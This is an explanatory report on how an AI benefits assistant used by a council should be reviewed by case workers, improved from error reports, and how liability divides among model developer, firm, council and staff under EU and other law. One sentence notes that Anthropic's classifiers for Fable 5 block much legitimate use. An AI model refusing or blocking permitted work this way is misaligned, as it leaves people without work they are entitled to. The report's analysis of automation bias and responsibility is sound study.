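In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing a RAG assistant's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

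The assistant clearly helped the physicians, but they would have been poor reviewers of its answers. The published counts imply that it was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, which is better than the physicians did with its help. They gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong (a c of 34 per cent) and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (an o of 10 per cent). At these rates, review would reduce errors only if the assistant got more than 24 per cent of its answers wrong. (Chanda and colleagues did not make this calculation.) The physicians were answering questions rather than checking the assistant against a rulebook, so a case worker who consults the regulations should do better.

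Sources both helped and misled the same physicians. Among physicians who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the assistant, 23 of 25 kept their own answer when no source seemed to support the assistant's. Only 8 of 23 did so when at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the result.

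Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which built confidence, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

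Other experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the figure understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

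Neither of these experiments used a language model. A randomised trial that did, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians would have caught.

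Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the assistant improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If the case worker caught 40 per cent of the 20 errors instead of 60 per cent, about 32 answers would be wrong after her review.

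### People and models together

A model's accuracy in tests can also be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Given the scenarios directly, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group without them. Users often gave the models incomplete information. A case worker could similarly forget to mention that the landlord is a relative, and even a reliable assistant would then answer the wrong question.

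Experts have this problem too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. In two later randomised trials, AI improved physicians' scores, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the physicians did not clearly beat the AI alone.

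*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns:

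| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task better than the AI also know better when to overrule it, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The council should therefore measure how case workers and the assistant perform on real benefits questions, separately and together, before choosing who makes the final decision. It may still want a person to decide for legal or ethical reasons, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

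Most of those experiments predate today's language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss does not appear when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effects could be used for the second comparison, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

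*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the 2024 analysis, argues that the participants had little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback on purpose, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

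Case workers seldom learn that an answer was wrong until weeks later, if at all. The council could try Berger and colleagues' idea at little cost by giving them 50 practice answers, 10 of them wrong, and showing the correct rule after each one. The exercise would also measure c and o, but the council would have to pool the results, because a case worker who catches 6 of the 10 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent.

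### From a report to a change in the product

When a case worker reports a bad answer, the report has to pass through several hands before the assistant improves:

1. The firm's software saves the report with the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and the product version, and removes the claimant's details.
2. A benefits specialist decides whether the answer was wrong.
3. An engineer looks for the cause. The council must replace a missing local policy, and the firm can fix the search or the instructions. If the model itself is at fault, the firm can work around the problem and notify the model developer, who may or may not use the report in later training.
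4. The firm adds the question to its tests, so that the same error doesn't return unnoticed.
5. Someone tells the case worker what happened. If nobody does, she will probably stop reporting.

These reports don't represent all errors, because people can report only what they notice. Suppose the assistant makes 100 errors about disability benefits and 100 about students' entitlements. Case workers know the disability rules well and report 30 per cent of those errors, but only 5 per cent of the errors about students. The firm receives 30 reports about disability benefits and 5 about students, and could wrongly conclude that disability errors are six times as common. It should use reports to find particular faults and its random checks to estimate how common they are. Reports may also drop either because the assistant has improved or because staff have given up reporting errors.

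The people who advise on design can be just as unrepresentative. A council that asks for volunteers will tend to get confident staff who like software, and claimants may not be invited because they never use the assistant. Yet a claimant might be the only one to point out that a letter drafted by the assistant is impossible to understand. The council should therefore include claimants, people who read with difficulty and case workers who dislike the product.

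### Designs that give users control

*User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) reviewed 60 papers that tested designs with users and sorted them into seven groups. The examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Design | What the user wants to do | Example in the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy controls | Verify facts | A link opens the regulation at the relevant line |
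| Help built into a workflow | Keep control of expert work | The software pauses before it fills in an award |
| Explanations | Understand why the model gave an answer | The rule appears beside the answer |
| Participation | Learn about the model and shape its behaviour | Staff attend a workshop and try to make it fail |
| Co-writing | Write or revise text with the model | The case worker edits a draft letter |
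| Style | Judge reliability from the wording | The answer states which rule is missing |
| Privacy tools | Control which personal data the model receives | A warning appears before she sends a claimant's name |

Belosevic found that many of these designs demand a lot from users. The designs often depend on people being able to interpret a confidence score, and few studies show whether users benefit from verification tools or ignore them. Feedback usually changes only superficial features such as tone. Some designs leave users to correct errors without making any organisation accountable for them. Her survey is interpretive, and two people sorted the papers by discussion, so the groups are more useful as a list of options than as a ranking.

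Three features would suit the council's case workers.

**Visible sources.** The assistant should display the exact source passage and its dates, because a case worker can check a short passage faster than a long linked document. But Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that a source can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so the firm should test whether case workers notice when a genuine passage doesn't support the answer beside it.

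The case worker should be able to correct an answer and attach the right rule without retyping the question. The software must show whether her correction affects only this conversation or also goes to the firm. A specialist should check the correction before it reaches other users, because a mistake could spread to the whole office.

When the case worker is unsure, she should be able to ask a named specialist instead of replacing the model's answer with her own guess. If that cut the share of correct answers she wrongly overturns from 2 per cent to 0.5, her review of 1,000 answers with 20 errors would leave 13 wrong instead of 28. The claimant instead needs a way to reach someone with the authority to reopen the decision.

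### Trust after an error

Even if the firm fixes a fault quickly, staff may stay wary. In Martell and colleagues' trivia experiment, *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, participants rated both their trust in the model and how reliable each answer seemed. After an error, the reliability ratings recovered far faster than trust, so people could see that the later answers were good and still not fully trust the model. The researchers warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but participants saw only 17 more answers after the error, which is too few to show this.

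Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model assistant. Participants trusted the assistant more when it acknowledged its mistakes than when it didn't, and acknowledging them early tended to work better. Outside an experiment, though, an assistant can acknowledge only the errors that a person or program has detected.

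Studies of robots cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) found that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as errors accumulate. A broken promise lowered trust more than a failure after a simpler response. The firm should therefore promise that an error will never happen again only if it has a test or filter that would catch it.

Restoring trust is useful only if the assistant is reliable. If it still gives the wrong earnings limit, a well-written apology makes case workers more likely to pass the error on. After fixing the error, the firm could tell staff that the assistant used last year's limit between 6 and 20 April, that it has since answered 200 test questions on earnings correctly, and that backdated claims still need a manual check. The firm should also send the council a list of the affected answers, so case workers can contact the claimants who received wrong advice.

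## Dividing responsibility among developers, builders, organisations and users

Suppose the benefits assistant quotes last year's earnings limit, the case worker passes it on, and the claimant goes without £90 a week for six weeks. Someone who asks who is responsible could mean any of four things:

- who could have prevented the error;
- who had a duty to prevent it;
- who must explain it to the claimant;
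- who pays for the harm.

Different parties can be responsible for the same mistake in different ways. The software firm could have removed the old limit, while the council may have had a legal duty to give correct advice. A council officer who never touched the software may have to explain the mistake, and an insurer that could not have prevented it may have to pay.

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues assign 16 of their twenty strategies to developers alone, but this describes only who can carry out a measure, which doesn't establish who has a duty to do so. A case worker can look up every answer in the regulations, but whether she must depends on her instructions and on how much time the council gives her. Having a duty is also different from having to pay for harm. A firm can neglect a duty without harming anyone, and some laws make a manufacturer pay even if it was careful.

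### Duties for those who know and can act

Barrett and colleagues would assign all risk management tasks, not only testing, to organisations with the information and ability to do them. This includes organisations that have the opportunity to develop the ability, so the benefits firm couldn't avoid testing for outdated limits by never hiring anyone who knows benefits law.

The rule is easiest to apply when one party has both the knowledge and the control, which is uncommon. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. The organisations that use the models know their own work best but may never hear of those weaknesses, because a supplier may keep them confidential or be unaware of them. Some risks also appear only when someone combines parts from different suppliers.

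Reed and colleagues propose keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible and giving its suppliers duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge and control. (Microsoft, which sells AI services to such organisations, funded the work.) For the benefits assistant, the suppliers' duties would have to include passing on information. The model developer may know that a new version follows supplied documents less closely, but the firm can prepare for the change only if someone tells it.

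Overlapping duties can also make people less careful. Suppose the firm would miss 5 per cent of new regulations if it alone were responsible for checking them. If the council shares the task and each relies on the other, each might check only 70 per cent. Together they would miss 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3, if their checks are independent). Sharing information widely is useful, but one party should be responsible for each task.

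### The case for fixing problems upstream

Some problems are cheaper to fix once, in the model, than in every product built on it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, and they consider it more reliable to do this in the model than through many overlapping safeguards. If 400 firms each spent £25,000 on a filter, they would spend £10 million in total, so a £2 million fix by the model developer that replaced those filters would save £8 million. The developer is also the only party that can filter the pre-training data.

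Local knowledge, by contrast, is easier for the benefits firm to supply, because it needs to know only the rules behind its own product, while the model developer would have to learn the rules behind all 400.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses how companies further down the chain may also weaken a model's safeguards or give it new abilities when they fine-tune or otherwise modify it. The original developer can't foresee every modification, and if it were responsible for all of them, it might forbid harmless ones. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 show how much legitimate use a cautious developer can block.

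Regulating modifiers directly is also difficult, because they are numerous and range from individuals to large corporations. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and rules that make original developers reduce the risks of modification. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their main concern is severe misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, where one bad modification could do great damage. Their case for regulating original developers is much weaker for errors such as a wrong earnings limit.

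### The case for those who know the context

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules should target uses and their effects. The same model can produce children's stories with unsuitable material, legal documents with invented facts and code with security holes. A rule for the model as a whole cannot account for these differences, so regulators rely on features such as size and computing power, which are easy to measure but are poor indicators of harm.

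A product with a defined task is also easier to test than its underlying model, which supports this position. Evaluators can check its answers against known ones, limit the test to the inputs it will receive, and have someone else repeat the test. The council can therefore hold the firm to an error rate on benefits questions, whereas nobody could set one meaningful error rate for everything the underlying model might do.

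The party that knows the context may have little power over the technology. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software companies in the United States sometimes shifted risk management onto end users who lacked practical control. The council knows what bad advice does to a claimant but can't inspect the model's training. It can reasonably be held responsible for the service as a whole, provided it can get information and fixes from its suppliers. Wang and colleagues recommend that rules cover the whole chain of risk for a given use, rather than only the last party.

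### What a warning can shift

Another view is that people who knowingly accept a risk should bear the result. This is fair when a warning gives them a real choice. If the firm tells case workers not to use the assistant for backdated claims and one does so anyway, she has chosen to take the risk. A notice under every answer saying "AI can make mistakes" doesn't give her a real choice, because it doesn't indicate which answers to check.

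Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, imagines a six-sided die that causes damage if the same number comes up five times in a row. He suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility from the die's maker to the person who rolls it. He puts the chance of damage at 0.01 per cent, which is roughly right for one number chosen in advance (1 in 7,776), but the chance for any number is 1 in 1,296. If 100,000 people each rolled the die five times, about 77 would suffer the damage. Shifting responsibility to them would not reduce that number unless the warning also persuaded some people not to roll.

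In the council's office, a warning to the case worker can't count as consent from the claimant, who suffers the harm but never sees the assistant.

### Grading responsibility by layer

Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, published his article in *PNAS* on 30 October 2026. He argues that before any machine-learning system learns anything, people choose what it optimises, and that others then choose its data, setting, requests and supervision. Even an output that nobody wanted therefore results from decisions by identifiable people. The last column below applies his five layers to the benefits assistant.

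| Layer | Choices made there | Who makes them here |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training rewards or penalises | The model developer and its investors |
| 1. Training | Data, architecture and human feedback | The model developer |
| 2. Deployment | Purpose, audience, instructions and safeguards | The firm and the council |
| 3. Use | The request | The case worker |
| 4. Care after release | Watching for harm and correcting it | The case worker, the council and the firm |

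At each layer, Hilbert would ask whether the party intended its choice, whether the choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the blame the party should bear. A party is more culpable the more specifically it intended the output. Parties with only a general intention are judged by what they knew or should have known. Someone who tricks a model into writing a threatening letter would bear more blame than the company that trained it, unless the company's safeguards were inadequate.

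This grading works well for deliberate misuse and for products designed to keep people hooked. It helps less with mistakes. Nobody intended the assistant to quote last year's limit, so specific intent doesn't distinguish the parties, and the result depends on what each of them knew and could have done, which is close to Barrett and colleagues' rule. Hilbert gives no formula for turning the answers into percentages. He notes that a court couldn't simply multiply the layers' probabilities, because the layers influence one another. He expects courts to divide fault by rules they already use.

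His account is more convincing as a way to identify everyone who contributed than as a way to divide responsibility among them. He has also given expert testimony in litigation over AI and social media algorithms, so he is not a detached observer of the cases he discusses.

### When many contributors leave nobody answerable

The firm may blame the model, the model developer may blame the firm's documents, and the council may blame both. Each could be partly right, so a claimant can end up with no one to pursue. She would also struggle to prove a case, because her opponents hold the logs and the model.

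Joint and several liability is one remedy courts already have for harm they can't easily divide among the parties responsible. Suppose a claimant loses £1,000, and the firm is 60 per cent to blame, the council 30 and the model developer 10. If the firm goes bankrupt and each party owes only its own share, she receives £400. If each is liable for the whole, she can collect the full £1,000 from the council, which must then try to recover the others' shares. This protects the claimant, but the cost may fall on whoever has money rather than whoever was most at fault.

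Hilbert also suggests that when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts could presume that it was defective unless the company shows that it took adequate care. Another suggestion is that an industry could pay into a common fund. The United States has such a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose, and about 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund pays people sooner, but on its own it gives a careless company little reason to improve.

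Responsibility can also be unclear within a single organisation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to assign four roles, which DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the code, developers must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The benefits firm could do this on a small scale. Its head of product might own the risk of outdated rules, while a specialist monitors the rules, a director oversees the work, and someone outside the product team checks it.

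### Roles under the EU AI Act

If the council is in an EU country, the AI Act treats the model developer as the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the firm as the provider of an AI system, and the council as the deployer. The case worker would not normally be a deployer, because she uses the assistant under the council's authority. The amended Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke edition, 2026).

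The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A tool that tells a case worker whether a particular claimant qualifies could well be high-risk, while one that only finds a paragraph in the regulations might not be.

A disclaimer may not keep a product out of the high-risk category. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines on general-purpose systems that the European Commission issued in May 2026. To stay out of the high-risk category, a provider would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. If those materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable, a ban in the terms of service would not be enough.

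### When a modification changes a firm's role

A council can become a provider without writing any software. If it buys a general writing assistant and instructs it to assess housing claims, the change of purpose could make the system high-risk and the council its provider. An organisation also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk.

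According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act as amended in 2026 then requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving targeted access for testing. The provider is exempt if it had "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The council could therefore acquire a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them, so it should read the supplier's terms before changing how it uses a product.

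Fine-tuning can also turn a firm into the provider of a new model, though this should be rare. In 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. A common estimate of training computation is

calculations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the benefits firm fine-tuned this model once on 5,000 replies of 500 tokens each, it would use about 10¹⁸ calculations, roughly a two-millionth of the threshold. The firm would remain the provider of its own product but not become the provider of a new model.

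### Duties in force and duties postponed

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law in force since 27 July according to Cooley, postponed the high-risk duties but left others in place.

| Applies from | Main duties | Who must act here |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model | The model developer |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Mainly the firm |
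| 2 December 2026 | No systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent | Everyone the ban covers |
| 2 December 2027 | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy for stand-alone high-risk systems | The firm, with separate duties for the council |
| 2 August 2028 | Similar duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | Makers of products such as medical devices |

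The law firm Cobalt stresses that the delay did not cover the transparency duties. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the date of the new bans, and the trade body Leaseurope gives both dates for high-risk systems.

If the benefits assistant is high-risk, the Act will require the firm to declare the assistant's accuracy in the instructions for use from December 2027. Until then, the council has to use its contract to demand accuracy figures. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that accuracy is a suitable measure for every task. When an AI agent allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, efficiency, fairness and local priorities may conflict, and no decision is clearly correct. The requirement would suit the assistant's simpler work, such as stating an earnings limit, because the answer has a correct value.

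Under the Act as adopted in 2024, for most of these rules, a provider or deployer that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. Each country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities. The fines don't compensate the claimant.

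### Product liability for software

Under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, a claimant seeking compensation must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product, even when a company supplies it as a cloud service, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market also becomes liable as its manufacturer, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

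None of this is likely to help the claimant who lost housing support. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data. It doesn't cover money lost in other ways, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. She might have a claim if the loss made her ill, but she would have to link the illness to a defect in the software. The firm might also argue that a wrong answer is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. Only individuals can claim, so the council couldn't use the directive to recover its own costs.

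The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write them into national law. In late October, Germany's preparations were well advanced and Spain's were at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft law by 4 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years.

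The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist parties disagree about reviving such rules.

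Italy has introduced its own rules, described in Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system there have had new rights to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and a direct claim against the defendant's insurer. The United Kingdom has not changed its law, but its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether software and AI should count as products.

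### What courts have decided

Other areas of law do cover lost money. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$650 in damages. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a council would be unwise to rely on a link to the correct rule as a defence.

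Warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v OpenAI*, which a court in Georgia decided in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he didn't believe or publish the claim. Air Canada's customer, by contrast, believed the chatbot and spent money because of it. The benefits claimant is more like the airline's customer than the journalist.

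Professionals who use a chatbot can't pass their duties on to it. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after the judge asked for copies. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case concerned their duty to the court, and he didn't decide whether OpenAI was also at fault.

Hilbert argues that American courts are converging on holding AI companies responsible, but three of his four main cases are early rulings on whether a claim could go ahead. He writes that a company in *Mobley v Workday* was "held liable" for software that screens job applicants. Blycha and colleagues more accurately say that the 2024 ruling allowed a claim that the vendor had acted as the employer's agent. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, which concerned a teenager's suicide, a judge was not prepared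 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech "at this stage". In the fourth case, a jury found against Meta and Google, but the case was about the design of social media apps.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety. No court has ruled on these claims.

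### What contracts can and cannot move

Companies can agree by contract which of them bears a cost. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. Such a clause can bind a customer who agreed to it, within the limits of the law, but the benefits claimant has signed nothing with the firm or the model developer.

The most important figure in the contract between the firm and the council may be the cap on liability. A cap that seems generous for a single mistake may be far too low if the software repeats it. Suppose one outdated document leads to 300 wrong decisions that cost £1,000 each. If the contract limits the firm's liability to a year's fee of £60,000, the council has to pay the other £240,000.

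Matheson advises companies to establish who can change each critical part of a digital product, who reviews its performance and who decides on remedies. That advice is for life-science companies, but the council could build its contract around the same points. It should also settle:

- how the council recovers money that it has paid to claimants;
- how long the firm keeps its logs, and who may read them;
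- which information from the model developer the firm may share;
- who bears the cost if the records needed to find the cause are missing.

### A responsibility table for the benefits assistant

The table below shows one workable way to divide responsibility. The council answers to the claimant in every row, because she dealt only with the council. The last column therefore names who must explain a failure to the council's leadership and accept the consequences.

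| Measure | Who acts | Who supplies information | Who checks | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and filter the training data | Model developer | Model developer | Firm, through its own tests | Firm for its choice of model, with any claim on the developer under their contract |
| Manage changes of model | Firm | Model developer, by giving notice | Firm, by rerunning its tests | Firm |
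| Load national rules and their dates | Firm | The government, which publishes them | Council's benefits specialist | Firm |
| Supply local policies | Council's policy team | Council's housing staff | Benefits specialist | Head of policy |
| Write instructions and set guardrails | Firm | Case workers, by reporting bad answers and refusals | Benefits specialist, on a sample | Firm |
| Test the whole product | Firm | Council, by providing realistic cases | Benefits specialist | Firm |
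| Check high-risk answers | Case worker | Firm, by showing passages and dates | Team manager, on a sample | Team manager for time and training; case worker if she had both and skipped the check |
| Keep logs | Firm | Model developer, by identifying the version | Outside auditor | Firm |
| Correct decisions and compensate claimants | Benefits manager | Firm, by listing the affected answers | A reviewer outside the benefits office | Benefits manager |

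The firm appears often in the last column because it chose the model and assembled the product. It may still have a claim against the model developer, but the council shouldn't have to investigate a company it has no contract with.

### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose the weekly earnings limit rises from £400 to £430 on 6 April. The firm loads the new regulation on time but forgets to put an end date on the old one and doesn't rerun its tests. On 9 April, a case worker asks about a claimant who earns £415. The search returns the old regulation, and the assistant replies that she earns too much.

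The screen shows the passage and its start date, and nothing looks wrong. The council's policy is to check every earnings question by hand in April, but the team manager has shortened appointments from 30 minutes to 20. The case worker skips the check and turns the claimant down.

On 20 April, a benefits specialist finds the error in a sample of answers. The firm corrects the date the same day but takes a month to list the 40 affected claimants. The council restores this claimant's support on 21 May.

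The log contains the old passage, so the model followed the text it received. The model developer had no practical way to prevent the error. The firm is responsible for the missing date, the skipped test and the slow list, and the team manager is responsible for the shortened appointments. The case worker could have looked up the limit, but it would be unfair to discipline her for skipping a check she had no time to make.

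The benefits manager explains the mistake to the claimant and pays her the missing £540. The error costs about £160, made up of a £60 late-rent charge, which the council refunds, and about £100 of staff time. The £540 isn't included because she was already owed it. If the other 39 cases cost the same, the total is £6,400. Under a contract that gives the firm 70 per cent of the blame for such an error, the firm pays £4,480 and the council pays £1,920.

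If the log had contained the new regulation and the assistant had still given the old limit, the firm would be responsible for how it chose and tested the model, and could take the matter up with the model developer. If a local policy had been missing, the council would bear the cost itself. If the firm had kept no log, nobody could tell these cases apart, and the contract should then presume the firm was at fault.
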